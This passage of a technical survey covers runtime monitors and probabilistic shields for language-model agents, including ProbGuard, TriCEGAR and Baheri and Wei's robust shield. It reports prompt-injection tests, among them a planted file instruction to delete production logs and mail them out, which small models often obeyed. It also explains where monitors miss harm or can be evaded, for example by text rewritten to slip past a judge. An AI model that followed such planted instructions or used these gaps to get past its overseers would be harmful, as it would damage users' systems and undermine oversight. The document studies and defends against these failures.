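The guarantee also depends on the inputs. The developer can measure a tool's failure rate on test data and use the upper end of a Clopper-Pearson interval, but an attacker who writes text that a redaction tool misses can make the true rate much higher. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume that attackers cannot do this. They also need a rule for how each tool passes on sensitive data, which is easy to write for a copy command but not for a script the agent has just written.

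## Warning and intervening at runtime with a learned chain

ProbGuard uses a learned chain to intervene before an agent does harm. At each step, it maps the agent's situation to a state of the chain and looks up the probability that the run will stay safe from there. If this probability is below a threshold θ, ProbGuard either stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt, so a higher θ makes the monitor stricter.

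In an example from Wang and Wei, the household agent plans to leave the kitchen while the stove is on. The learned chain gives a probability of 0.86 that the run will stay safe, below the threshold of 0.9. ProbGuard therefore adds to the prompt the safety rule, the current state, and the transition that makes a violation likely, with its probability. The language model receives this information before it chooses its next action, but nothing forces it to comply.

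Calling the model checker takes 430 milliseconds on average. Because the chain stays the same during a run, ProbGuard can compute the probabilities for all states in advance. This reduces the delay to 13 milliseconds for a chain with eight states and to under 50 milliseconds for one with 32 states. Both delays are short compared with the time a language model needs to respond.

The four-state chain of the database agent shows what the threshold does. The probability of staying safe is 97.0% in W and 87.9% in U. If the monitor stops the run at the first warning, these are the results for three thresholds:

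| Threshold | Where the monitor stops the run | Runs that do harm | Runs that finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85 | nowhere | 3.0% | 97.0% |
| 0.90 | in U | 0% | 75.0% |
| 0.98 | in W, at the start | 0% | 0% |

With the threshold at 0.90, the monitor stops a quarter of all runs, and only 12.1% of the stopped runs would have ended in harm. The chain's probabilities are exact in this example, so the false alarms come from the rarity of harm, not estimation error.

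### Household agents: fewer unsafe runs, fewer finished tasks

Wang and Wei tested ProbGuard on tasks from SafeAgentBench, a safety benchmark for simulated household agents. The agent used GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from 2024. For each task, they learned a chain from 30 traces.

The table's last column is a comparison that is not in the paper. It gives the share of unsafe runs that would remain if a monitor stopped runs at random until the completion rate fell to the same level.

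| Intervention | Threshold | Unsafe | Completed | Unsafe with random stopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 40.63% | 59.38% | – |
| stop | 0.3 | 29.17% | 48.96% | 33.5% |
| stop | 0.5 | 21.35% | 41.14% | 28.1% |
| stop | 0.7 | 5.20% | 20.31% | 13.9% |
| stop | 0.9 | 2.60% | 10.42% | 7.1% |
| add a warning | 0.9 | 14.07% | 47.74% | 32.7% |

Stopping at the strictest threshold prevents 94% of the unsafe runs but also 82% of the completed ones. Most of the reduction would therefore occur even if the monitor stopped runs without regard to risk. The chain does help, since 2.60% is well below 7.1%. A rough calculation from the four stopping results gives ProbGuard an AUROC of about 0.63, compared with 0.5 for guessing. This assumes that every run without a monitor was either unsafe or completed, as the percentages in the first row suggest.

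Adding a warning works much better than stopping the agent. About as many runs complete the task as with stopping at a threshold of 0.3, and half as many are unsafe. But about 38% of runs with warnings end neither in harm nor in a completed task, so the agent often fails to find a safe way to finish.

It's unclear how much of this improvement comes from the chain. The warning includes the safety rule, and reminding the agent of the rule at every step might have a similar effect. Wang and Wei do not report testing this. Their comparison of ProbGuard with AgentSpec, an earlier tool that checks hand-written rules after each action, measures token use rather than safety. They report that ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens.

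The paper doesn't give the number of test runs. All but one of the percentages are multiples of 1/192 to within 0.01 percentage points, so there were probably about 192 runs per setting. In that case, the strictest threshold reduced unsafe runs from 78 to five. The reduction is too large to be chance, but the 2.60% is uncertain, with a 95% interval from about 1% to 6%. Because each task had its own chain, the results also provide little evidence about tasks missing from the log.

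### Driving: early warnings and false alarms

The other evaluation used Apollo, a self-driving system that combines neural networks with hand-written control logic and contains no language model. Wang and Wei included it to show that ProbGuard does not depend on how the monitored system makes its decisions. The results are therefore evidence about the method but not about language-model agents.

They learned a separate chain for each of seven scenarios from a tool that generates traffic violations. The warning time is the simulated time between the first warning and the violation. To measure false alarms, they also ran the monitor on safe drives from six scenarios, including pedestrian crossings and lane changes.

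| Scenario and rule | Warning time at θ = 0.3 | θ = 0.5 | θ = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stop at a yellow light | 15.84 s | 15.84 s | 15.84 s |
| 2. Stop at a red light | 13.41 s | 13.41 s | 13.41 s |
| 3. No collision | 0.34 s | 1.76 s | 23.87 s |
| 4. Stop at a red light | 0.01 s | 0.01 s | 15.15 s |
| 5. Stop at a red light | 6.22 s | 9.33 s | 21.06 s |
| 6. No collision | 12.57 s | 23.02 s | 38.66 s |
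| 7. Yield in a traffic jam | 0.77 s | 0.77 s | 0.77 s |
| **False alarms on safe drives** | **0%** | **75%** | **100%** |

The longest warning, 38.66 seconds, comes from a setting that raises an alarm on every safe drive. A monitor that always sounded an alarm at the start would do at least as well on both measures. The useful results are for θ = 0.3, which produced no false alarms. At that setting, the warning time ranges from 15.84 seconds to almost nothing, and is under a second in three of the seven scenarios.

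Those three warnings may come too late. One check takes about 101 milliseconds, slightly longer than the car's 100-millisecond control cycle. Wang and Wei therefore suggest running the monitor less often, for example once every ten cycles, which is once per second. At that rate, the monitor could miss all three warnings. The 0.01-second warning is useless however often the monitor runs, because the check takes ten times as long.

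Wang and Wei attribute the false alarms mainly to the strict thresholds and partly to estimation error. The choice of training scenarios may also be a cause. In the left-turn stress test of scenario 3, the chain puts a slow-moving car's risk of collision at 47% with no priority traffic ahead and 57% with a priority vehicle ahead. Those figures may be right for the stress test but would be far too high for ordinary driving. A chain learned from dangerous scenarios can therefore raise alarms on safe drives even if its estimates are accurate for those scenarios.

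ProbGuard usually warned earlier than REDriver, an older monitor that measures how close the car is to breaking a rule. But the paper gives no false-alarm rates for REDriver, and a monitor can warn earlier simply because its threshold is stricter. A fair comparison would set both monitors to the same false-alarm rate.

### ProbGuard without hand-written predicates

Cho and colleagues implemented ProbGuard's method themselves and compared it with their failure classifier on five public datasets. These datasets had no safety predicates, so the researchers used each activity as a state. They marked the activities most typical of failed runs as "unsafe" and scored each run by the highest probability of reaching one of them within a set number of steps.

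| Dataset | ProbGuard's method (AUROC) | Classifier of Cho and colleagues (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench telecom | 0.709 | 0.941 |
| tau2-bench airline | 0.723 | 0.864 |
| tau2-bench retail | 0.566 | 0.779 |
| SWE-agent | 0.683 | 0.799 |
| SWE-smith | 0.525 | 0.703 |
| Mean | 0.641 | 0.817 |

The comparison favours ProbGuard in some respects. Cho and colleagues tried 20 configurations and reported the best result for each dataset. They also reversed the ranking whenever that gave a higher score.

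But the chain had much less information. It used only the order of activities, while the classifier also used message lengths and error counts and was trained directly on the outcomes of past runs. The "unsafe" states were also only signs that a task might fail. Editing a file is not harmful just because failed runs contain many edits. The result therefore shows that ProbGuard's method predicts task failure poorly when nobody supplies predicates, but gives little evidence of how well it predicts harm with supplied predicates.

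Cho and colleagues partly attribute the gap to ProbGuard's states receiving too few visits. This is unlikely, because their own automata also have one state per activity. The classifier's additional information is a better explanation. In a separate test on SWE-agent, the best score based only on transition probabilities or activity sequences reached an AUROC of 0.626, against 0.813 for the classifier's features. On SWE-smith, however, transition probabilities alone did as well as the features.

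### An alarm for unlikely runs

TriCEGAR has an alarm that needs neither a list of unsafe states nor examples of harm. It warns when a run is improbable under the learned decision process. For the first k steps of a run, Koohestani and colleagues add up the logarithms of the transition probabilities:

ℓ_k = Σ log P(s_i, a_i, s_{i+1}), for i from 0 to k − 1

Longer runs nearly always have lower likelihoods, so the program compares a run only with the first k steps of earlier runs. It does this at fixed checkpoints, such as 10, 20 and 30 steps. If μ_k and σ_k are the mean and standard deviation of ℓ_k in earlier runs, the program warns when

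ℓ_k < μ_k − zσ_k

With z = 1.645, about 5% of normal runs would trigger a warning at a given checkpoint if the values followed a normal distribution.

Koohestani and colleagues generated 1,000 normal traces of random file operations and 1,000 altered traces that were extremely long or short, had an unusual ratio of reads to writes, or contained malformed file paths. The alarm detected the unusual lengths and ratios, but it raised many false alarms for the ratios. The paper gives no detection or false-alarm rates, so the experiment shows only that the alarm runs and can respond to large changes.

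The formula omits the probability that the agent selects a given tool, and better states would not fix this. P(s, a, s′) is only the probability of a result after the agent has selected the tool. Suppose an agent calls a deletion tool once in 1,000 runs and the tool always works. The call has a probability of 1 under the formula and adds log 1 = 0 to the sum, so it has no effect on the alarm. This omission may also have contributed to the poor results for read–write ratios, which depend on the agent's choice of tools. To account for rare choices, the program would have to multiply each probability by the observed frequency of the choice, n_sa/n_s, before taking the logarithm.

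TriCEGAR gives a probability of 0 to any transition that is missing from the log. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, a single new transition triggers a warning at the next checkpoint, even if the transition is harmless.

The checkpoints can also come too late. Only 2.8% of the database agent's runs are still going after ten steps, and by then almost all the harm has happened. Even with earlier checkpoints, the alarm would measure how unusual a run is rather than how dangerous it is, so harm that an agent does routinely would look normal.

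### Ranking and calibration

A monitor's risk estimates can be judged on ranking and calibration. The ranking is good if harmful runs tend to get higher estimates than safe ones, which AUROC measures. Calibrated estimates match the observed frequencies, so about 10% of the situations given a 10% risk end in harm.

Neither property implies the other. A monitor that reports a 3.0% risk for every run of the database agent is calibrated, but it cannot distinguish one run from another. A monitor that reports a tenth of the true risk, 0.3% in W and 1.2% in U, ranks the states perfectly. But with a threshold of 0.9 it never warns, because the probability of staying safe that it reports never falls below 98.8%.

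*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) provides an example of each from an agent that states its own confidence of success. Before training, its average confidence was 0.475, while the success rate measured over steps was 0.057. Its confidence was still useful for ranking tasks, since the quarter in which it was most confident succeeded 56% of the time, compared with 20% for all tasks. Training lowered its average confidence to between 0.082 and 0.163. The paper attributes much of the improvement in calibration to the agent learning the overall success rate, which it can do without distinguishing good runs from bad ones.

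Wang and Wei describe ProbGuard's probabilities as "well-calibrated", but they don't report a comparison of predicted and observed frequencies. A calibration test would group the monitor's predictions by predicted risk and count how many runs in each group ended in a violation. It would need new runs, because a chain fitted without smoothing always reproduces the share of harmful runs in the log it was fitted to.

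The property an alarm needs depends on how the developer chooses the threshold. Suppose a harmful run costs $1,000, and handing a run over to a person costs $50 and always prevents the harm. Handing over a run then saves money on average when its risk of harm exceeds 5%. To apply this rule directly, the developer needs calibrated probabilities. The monitor that reports a tenth of the true risk would never hand over a run, and harmful runs would cost an average of $30 per run.

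The developer can instead try several thresholds on held-out runs and keep the one with the lowest cost. *Alarm-Based Prescriptive Process Monitoring* (2018) calls this empirical thresholding. For the database agent, handing over in U costs $12.50 per run, compared with $30 for never handing over and $50 for always doing so. The developer would find this threshold even with the distorted probabilities, because the ranking is right. In tests on real business logs, *Fire Now, Fire Later* (2019) found significant benefits from tuning the threshold instead of fixing it in advance. An alarm with a tuned threshold therefore needs good ranking but not calibration. The developer must retune it if the costs or the mix of tasks changes, and the held-out runs must include enough harmful ones to estimate the cost of missing them.

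### When good ranking still gives a poor alarm

AUROC averages over all thresholds, but a developer can use only those with a tolerable number of false alarms. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, tested monitors that read a language model's activations, the numbers it computes internally. One test used AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants text in a tool's reply to get the agent to carry out an attacker's task. The agent attempted each case ten times. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.92 over individual attempts detected none of the 38 cases with a successful attack, at a threshold meant to give false alarms in at most 5% of cases.

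The more often a monitor checks a run, the more likely it is to raise a false alarm during that run. If each check of a safe run has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in ten checks is about 40%. A monitor that uses a learned chain checks the agent at every step, so the developer should measure false alarms per run rather than per check. One way to limit them is to record the highest estimated risk in each safe run and set the threshold so that only a few of these values exceed it.

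Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent safe runs to set a threshold that keeps false alarms below 5% with 95% confidence, and 29 for a limit of 10%. These runs must also resemble the agent's runs in actual use. On AgentDojo, two monitors whose thresholds were meant to limit false alarms to 10% had false-alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases.

Cho and colleagues' simple alarm for SWE-agent, which had an F1 score of 0.904, does much worse by this measure. It caught 95.5% of failures, and 85.9% of its alarms were correct. Since 84.3% of the runs fail, this implies that it also fired on about 84% of the successful runs. The alarm caught 39% of failures and fired on about 10% of successful runs when it used a stricter threshold on a single repetition metric.

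A small chain can also fail to raise any alarms when false alarms are limited. In *PrefixGuard*, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a recurrent neural network to predict failure from the steps so far, and built small automata with a version of Alergia that merges histories with similar failure rates. On average, the automata kept about 91% of the network's score for ranking risky moments. But when they limited false alarms to 10% of successful runs, the automata for WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, never raised an alarm.

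A small automaton has few distinct risk values, which limits the choice of alarm threshold. The researchers set each threshold using 136 successful WebArena runs, allowing at most 12 of them to trigger an alarm. In every automaton, at least 15 of these runs reached the state with the highest risk, so even an alarm for that state alone would have exceeded the limit. The network gave nearly every run a different highest risk, so a threshold between those values could keep alarms within the limit.

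The database agent has the same problem. About 23% of its safe runs enter U, so a monitor with a 10% limit on false alarms cannot raise an alarm there, although all the harm comes from U and the chain's probabilities are correct. Small automata can still work as monitors when few successful runs enter the riskiest state. On tau2-bench, Huang and colleagues' automata caught between 80% and nearly 100% of failures and raised false alarms on 5% to 10% of successful runs.

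More states give the developer more thresholds to choose from. On another benchmark, SkillsBench, 13 of 24 automata never raised an alarm. When the researchers made the merging test stricter, the automata grew from about a dozen states to 80 or more, and only one of the 24 still never raised an alarm. The ranking score changed by less than 0.03, so it was almost no help in telling whether an automaton could raise an alarm.

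A safety rule can also divide a state into cases with different risks. One state in a tau2-bench automaton had a 13.8% risk of failure within three steps. Huang and colleagues combined the automaton with a rule that the agent must read data between any two writes. The risk in that state was 9.8% if the agent was free to write, 15.8% if it still had to read first, and 30.8% if it had already broken the rule. A monitor could then warn in that state only if the agent had already broken the rule, instead of every time the agent entered it.

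## Shields that allow for error in the learned model

A shield checks every action and lets the agent execute only those permitted in the current state. After a warning from ProbGuard, by contrast, the language model still chooses the next action. Stopping a run leaves the task unfinished, whereas an agent with a shield can still look for another way to finish it.

### Shields built from a specified model

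*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced shields for agents that learn by trial and error. The engineer supplies a safety rule and an abstraction that lists the possible results of each action, without probabilities. An algorithm then treats the problem as a game in which an opponent picks the result of each action, and finds the states from which the agent can stay safe whatever the opponent picks. The shield permits an action only if every possible result is one of these states.

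Their example is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in up to 2 litres per second and has to stay open for at least three seconds. The shield therefore forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres.

A shield can give the agent a list of permitted actions or check the action the agent has chosen. *MENTOR* (2026) presents versions of both for language-model agents. One changes the probabilities of the next token while the model writes a tool's name and arguments. The other returns a verdict and advice as text, along with the tool's output.

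Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shield enforces the rule as long as the real environment does only what the abstraction allows. But the shield blocks every action that could lead to unavoidable harm, however unlikely. If every useful tool has a tiny chance of doing damage, the agent can't use any of them.

### Why a limit on each action is not enough

Many probabilistic shields permit an action if the probability of harm stays below a limit, assuming the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. The agent may not act that way, so the total risk can exceed the limit. Suppose an action does harm 4% of the time and otherwise leaves the agent in the same state. With a limit of 5%, the shield permits this action every time, and the probability of harm over ten uses is 34%.

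*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) points out that common shields of this kind do not guarantee an overall limit on the probability of harm, even if the model is exactly right. It also proves that a shield cannot always enforce such a limit without blocking some agents that would have respected it. Suppose each run goes to one of two rooms with equal probability, each room has a safe and a harmful action, and the probability of harm in a run must not exceed 50%. An agent that does harm only in the first room respects the limit, and so does one that does harm only in the second. A shield that blocks neither agent must permit the harmful action in both rooms, so it would also permit a third agent to take the harmful action in whichever room it reaches and do harm in every run.

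Estimated probabilities make the problem worse. The database agent's 30-run log contains nine visits to U, and the agent writes without confirmation in about three of them. Each such write does harm with probability 1/3, so there is a 30% chance that none of three writes does harm. The estimated probability of harm is then 0, and a shield permits every write, whatever its limit. An agent that always writes at once would do harm in 8.3% of runs behind this shield.

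### When each row lies somewhere in a set

An interval Markov decision process gives a range for each transition probability instead of a single number. It is one kind of robust Markov decision process, in which the analyst knows only that each row of probabilities lies in some set. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Suilen, Badings and colleagues, 2024) describes the calculation as a game in which the agent chooses actions and an opponent called "nature" chooses the worst row from each set.

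Suppose the database agent's row for U has these ranges:

| From U to | Range | Worst row | Best row |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 0.60 to 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| D | 0.10 to 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| H | 0.05 to 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

To find the worst row, the algorithm starts with the lower ends, which add up to 0.75. It gives the remaining 0.25 to the most dangerous next state until that state reaches its upper end, then to the next most dangerous. H gets 0.15 more and W gets the last 0.10. If the row for W is exact, the probability of harm from W is 6.1% with the worst row and 1.5% with the best. Robust value iteration repeats this choice in every round, because the ranking of states by danger can change as their values change.

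The algorithm treats each row separately. If the same unreliable server affects several rows, the worst case may combine errors that cannot occur together. The result is still a valid upper bound, but it may be too high. Suilen and colleagues explain that accounting for such connections makes the problem computationally much harder to solve in general.

Ranges also don't solve the problem of missing transitions. Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) point out in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that no number of observations can prove that a transition is impossible. The engineer has to know which transitions exist or assume a minimum probability for those that do. With a minimum of 0.01, for example, 368 identical results in a row are enough to rule out any other result with 95% confidence. For an agent's tools, the engineer would have to guess the minimum.

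### Robust shields for learned models

In *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026) build an interval model from a fixed dataset and permit an action if its worst-case risk is below a limit. On four benchmarks, the shield helped most when data was scarce. On Frozen Lake with small datasets, the shielded programs avoided the holes but did not reach the goal. The shield does not account for risks the agent has already taken, so it does not limit the risk of a whole run.

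Hamel-De le Court and colleagues solve this problem with a risk budget. At each step, the agent divides its remaining budget among the possible next states, and the worst-case average of the new budgets must not exceed the old one. Suppose the database agent starts in W with a budget of 5%. It can assign 1/3 to U, 2.8% to W and nothing to D, because 0.1 × 1/3 + 0.6 × 0.028 ≈ 0.05. The agent may then write immediately if the run enters U, but if the run stays in W, the 2.8% budget is too small to permit every later write.

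They prove that every agent that complies with the shield respects the limit on the robust model, and that every agent that respects the limit can comply with the shield. This does not contradict Heck and colleagues' result, because the agent has to commit in advance to where it will take risks. In the example with two rooms, it would have to assign the whole budget to one room. A language model does not produce such budgets, so another program would have to choose them.

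Hamel-De le Court and colleagues compared robust shields with shields based on point estimates in three simulated environments, each with two variants. The point-estimate shields often missed the required level of safety with small and moderate samples, while the robust ones met it. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes too wide for any robust shield to exist. The researchers measured safety on only 15 test episodes for each of three random seeds, which can reveal large failures but cannot confirm that a risk is small.

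A shield can also improve as data arrives. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes. In a simulation where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding dangerous one, 40% of episodes were unsafe without a shield and none were with it. But in an aircraft simulation, about 8% of shielded episodes were unsafe, above the 5% limit. The agent had found an imperfect route early and used it often, so that route's ranges were narrow and it looked safer than better routes with little data. The method also takes a random action 5% of the time, even if the shield forbids it, which would be unacceptable on a real database.

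### A certificate from an agent's logs

Baheri and Wei apply robust shielding to language-model agents. The engineer chooses predicates for the states and groups tool calls into a finite list of actions. If a call's danger depends on its arguments, the engineer can split it into several actions, such as deleting inside a protected directory and deleting outside it. One action, HALT, hands control to a person and ends the run safely. The shield lists the actions permitted in each state, always including HALT.

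The aim is to bound the probability of harm within T executed tool calls. The program uses logs to estimate a separate row of probabilities for each pair of state and action.

The number of observations for a row can depend on their results, which biases the estimate. Suppose a tool fails half the time, and an agent tries it once and then once more only if the first try failed. The failure rate in a log of one such run is 0 with probability 1/2, 1/2 with probability 1/4, and 1 with probability 1/4. The average is 37.5%, although the true rate is 50%.

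Baheri and Wei therefore fix a sample budget n₀ for each row before looking at the data. The program uses the first n₀ results and discards the rest. If a row has fewer than n₀ results, the program treats it as completely unknown and allows any probabilities over its possible next states. A developer who already has a log cannot use its counts to choose the budgets. For such logs, Baheri and Wei recommend separate data or a confidence method that stays valid at every sample size.

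For each row with enough data, the program draws a margin around the estimated probabilities. It measures the distance between two rows as the sum of the absolute differences between their entries, known as the L1 distance. If k is the number of possible next states, R the number of uncertain rows and 1 − δ the required confidence, the radius is

β = √((2/n₀) × ln((2^k − 2)R/δ))

With at least this confidence, every true row lies within the radius of its estimate.

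With three next states, two rows, δ = 0.05 and 1,000 samples, the logarithm is ln(6 × 2/0.05) = 5.48, and the radius is 0.105. Moving probability from one next state to another changes two entries by the same amount, so the worst row can move at most half the radius, or 0.052. The shield therefore treats an estimated harm probability of 0.10 as 0.152.

### From single rows to whole runs

The program then computes the highest probability of harm within k steps. For every state s that is neither unsafe nor halted, it repeats

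V_k(s) = max over permitted actions a, max over rows q in the set for (s, a), of Σ q(s′) V_{k−1}(s′)

Unsafe states always have the value 1, and the halted state has the value 0. The calculation combines the worst permitted actions with the worst rows that the data cannot rule out.

Suppose the database agent has only one action besides HALT in each of W and U, with the same estimated probabilities as in the original table and 1,000 samples per row. In the worst case, the steps from W to U and from U to H each have probability 0.152 instead of 0.10. The bound on the probability of harm from W is then 7.9% for a run of any length, compared with 3.0% from the estimates. The shield therefore cannot certify a limit of 5%, although the agent would meet it if the estimates were correct.

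To certify a bound of 5% with the same estimates, the developer needs about 4,400 samples of each row. Collecting that many for U takes roughly 14,500 ordinary runs. Alternatively, the shield can permit only HALT in U, which reduces the bound to 0 but stops a quarter of all runs.

The radius is larger than necessary when harm is rare. If 1,000 samples of an action contain no harm, the worst row still has a harm probability of 5.2%. Clopper-Pearson intervals for the same six transitions, with the same overall confidence, would put the upper limit at 0.55%. They are valid here if the Markov property holds exactly and the sample sizes are fixed in advance. A developer who needs to certify a risk of one in a thousand would therefore do better with these intervals, which Hamel-De le Court and colleagues use.

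### Why the bound covers any agent behind the shield

Baheri and Wei's bound holds however the agent chooses among the permitted actions. With one step left, the agent must take a permitted action, whatever it has read or planned, so its risk cannot exceed that of the most dangerous permitted action. This is also true if it chooses at random, because its risk is then an average over the permitted actions. The same argument applies with two steps left, then three, and so on up to T.

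The bound therefore covers an agent that deliberately tries to do harm. It also covers a new language model without recalculation, provided that the environment responds to each action as before. Blocking an action can change what the agent proposes next, but the bound holds however the agent reacts.

The developer can use the same data to choose the shield and to certify it, because the confidence statement is only that the true rows lie in their sets, which does not depend on what the shield permits. The developer cannot use that data to choose the states.

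A shield that permits nothing but HALT always meets the limit. To find a more useful one, Baheri and Wei start by permitting everything, then remove actions until the bound is low enough. At each step, they favour removals that reduce the risk most relative to how often a competent agent uses the action, and they try to keep the goal reachable. The procedure takes a few seconds in their experiments, but it may not find the least restrictive shield.

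### The grid: a valid but loose bound

The first test uses a 7 × 7 grid with a forbidden 3 × 3 block in the middle. The agent has 16 steps to get from one corner to the opposite one, and each move slips with probability 0.16. Because Baheri and Wei know the true probabilities, they can compute the exact risk.

For a shield built from 12,000 logged episodes with a risk limit of 10%, the certified risk of entering the forbidden block was at most 7.2%, and the true worst-case risk was 0.9%. An adversary that followed the worst strategy the shield permitted entered the block in 1.0% of 40,000 episodes. Without a shield, the worst agent enters it almost every time.

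Baheri and Wei then repeated the procedure with 100 independent datasets at each of two sizes:

| Logged episodes | Shields whose true risk was within the certified bound | Average certified risk | Average true worst-case risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 100 of 100 | 7.6% | 0.2% |
| 12,000 | 100 of 100 | 7.4% | 0.8% |

The true risk rose with more data because the shield could permit more actions. None of the 200 shields violated the guarantee, but violations were unlikely anyway because the bound was on average at least nine times the true risk.

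This caution restricts the agent. The shield built from 12,000 episodes forbids 50.5% of the relevant combinations of state and action. If the program could have used all the samples instead of discarding those beyond the budget, the shield would have forbidden 25.5%.

### The file sandbox: harm that never appears in the log

The second environment is the file-system sandbox. Besides confirmation, its states record whether the agent is in a protected directory, whether it can write there and whether it has issued a destructive call. The agent's task is to make a change in the protected directory after getting confirmation.

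One way to do harm is to gain write access before confirmation and then write or delete. The other is to delete a file elsewhere and then send data out. Baheri and Wei logged 4,000 episodes of a competent agent that does neither, so the log contains no harm. They built five shields from each log and repeated the experiment with 200 random seeds:

| Shield | Certified risk | Harm by an adversary | Combinations forbidden |
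|---|---|---|---|
| Point estimates | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Certificate for the logged agent only | 0 | 100% | 0% |
| Forbid anything seen fewer than ten times | none | 0% | 80.2% |
| Bayesian intervals | 0 | 0% | 8.3% |
| Baheri and Wei's robust shield | 0 | 0% | 4.2% |

The point-estimate shield assigns zero probability to unseen harmful transitions, so it certifies that harm is impossible and permits every action. The adversary then causes harm in every episode. The certificate is correct for the logged agent but does not apply to other agents.

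The robust shield treats the unseen actions as unknown and blocks those that could lead to harm. It forbids only four of 96 combinations, and the competent agent still succeeds in 99% of episodes. However, the shield can identify an unseen action as potentially harmful only because the engineer listed the harmful result among its possible next states. Since the certified risk is 0, the permitted actions must have almost no route to harm on that list. A classical shield could probably have blocked the same routes without any probabilities. The sandbox therefore shows the value of a complete list more than that of the statistical method, which the grid tests better.

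### Seven controllers behind one shield

Baheri and Wei next tested seven controllers with a robust shield for this sandbox. One was the scripted agent that produced the log. The other six came from running three small Qwen2.5 language models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, at temperature 0, where the model chooses its most likely output, and at temperature 1, where it samples. Each controller ran 150 episodes. In 39 of these, the first file the agent read contained an instruction to delete the production logs and mail them out.

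If a model proposed a forbidden action, the program blocked it and asked again. After the fourth refusal in a row, it halted the run. These are the five controllers for which the paper gives separate results:

| Controller | Unsafe without shield | Unsafe with shield | Success without shield | Success with shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted agent | 0% | 0% | 99.3% | 99.3% |
| 1.5B, temperature 0 | 70.7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
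| 3B, temperature 0 | 78.7% | 0% | 3.3% | 38.7% |
| 7B, temperature 0 | 20.7% | 0% | 55.3% | 55.3% |
| 7B, temperature 1 | 21.3% | 0% | 59.3% | 59.3% |

At temperature 0, the 7B model followed the hidden instruction in 31 of the 39 attacked episodes and was otherwise safe. The shield prevented all of this harm by blocking 39 attempts to delete. The 3B model usually tried to gain write access before getting confirmation. When the shield blocked this and the program prompted the model again, it often got the confirmation and then finished the task. The 1.5B model always started with a forbidden call and never succeeded.

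None of the 1,050 shielded episodes was unsafe. With 95% confidence, the average risk of the seven controllers is below 0.29%, and the risk of each is below 2%. These figures apply only to this sandbox and this mixture of attacked and ordinary episodes. Since the shield blocked the known routes to harm in a simulator with fixed rules, the result mainly confirms that the program worked as designed.

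### What the guarantee assumes

The predicates must contain all the history that affects what happens next, apart from small effects that the tolerance term covers.

The program must also evaluate the predicates correctly. A file system can report whether the agent has write access, but deciding whether an email contains personal data takes judgement. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) distinguishes facts that a program can check reliably from facts that need a fallible judge. Exact enforcement is possible only for the first kind. For the second, a developer has to balance missed violations against false blocks, and an attacker may be able to rewrite the text so that the judge misses a violation. *MENTOR* faces this problem too, because it uses a language model to extract facts from the task description and the tools' text output.

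The list of possible next states must be complete. Suppose the engineer assumes that sending a message cannot change the database, but the recipient is an automated assistant that carries out emailed instructions. The shield may then permit a message that leads to a deletion. More data about other actions would not reveal this possibility.

The requirement that the environment respond in the same way to every agent is also hard to meet. If the logged agent's writes do harm 10% of the time, a hostile agent may be able to choose a write that always does harm. The two agents' writes can count as the same action only if the differences in what they write do not affect the risk. Otherwise, the bound covers agents that differ in when they choose "ask" or "write", but not in what they write. People may also respond differently to different agents, since a persuasive agent may get confirmation more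 often than the logged one.

HALT must also be safe. Stopping halfway through moving records from one database to another could leave both unusable. The engineer would then have to treat the whole move as one action or provide a safe way to undo it.

The mathematical argument covers any agent if its assumptions hold, so the use of small models in the experiments does not weaken it. But a more capable agent is more likely to find a result that the engineer left off the list, or a harmful variant of an action that looks safe in the log. Neither the grid nor the sandbox can test this, because Baheri and Wei wrote both the environments and the lists. A stronger test would have a current frontier model play the attacker in a copy of a real system with its real tools. If harm then occurred with the shield in place at a rate well above the certified risk, that would be evidence that an assumption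 is false.

*NOMOS* (2026) tests a shield on the banking tasks of the AgentDojo benchmark. The shield uses fixed rules compiled from a written policy, with no learned probabilities. For two unrelated language models, the rules reduced the measured success rate of attacks to 0%. However, payments still went to the wrong recipient in 8 of 288 test cases with one model and 11 of 140 with the other, because the attacker had diverted them to the account's existing payees.

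## Changes after the model is learned

A learned chain describes one agent working on certain tasks for certain people during the period of the log. If the agent, the tasks or the people change, the computed probability of harm can become wrong, even if it was right at first.

### A different mix of tasks

Suppose an agent does harm in 1% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If 90% of its tasks are easy, it does harm in 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9% of runs. If users come to trust it with harder work, and half its tasks are now hard, it does harm in 10.5% of runs, even though it handles each task as before. *Run-Time Efficient Probabilistic Model Checking* (Filieri, Ghezzi and Tamburrelli, 2011) lists changes in how clients use a system among the reasons for checking models while the system runs.

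If the developer can tell hard tasks from easy ones in advance, they can correct for this with little effort by learning a separate chain for each kind and weighting the results by the current mix. Measuring the mix only requires counting incoming tasks, so the developer doesn't have to wait for harm to occur.

But the new weights also magnify the uncertainty in the original estimates. A log of 1,000 runs with the original mix contains about 100 hard tasks. If 20 of those ended in harm, the 95% Clopper-Pearson interval for hard tasks runs from 12.7% to 29.2%. This interval adds 1.7 percentage points of uncertainty to the overall risk when 10% of tasks are hard, and 8.3 points when 50% are. Reweighting also can't account for kinds of tasks that are missing from the log.

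### A new language model behind the same tools

Developers often replace an agent's language model or rewrite its prompt while keeping its tools. Cho and colleagues provide some evidence on whether a learned automaton still applies when the language model changes. For each of the three tau2-bench customer-service suites, they built one automaton from the traces of four language models. Each automaton replayed new traces from all four models with a fitness of 1.000. They conclude that one automaton can monitor agents with different language models without retraining.

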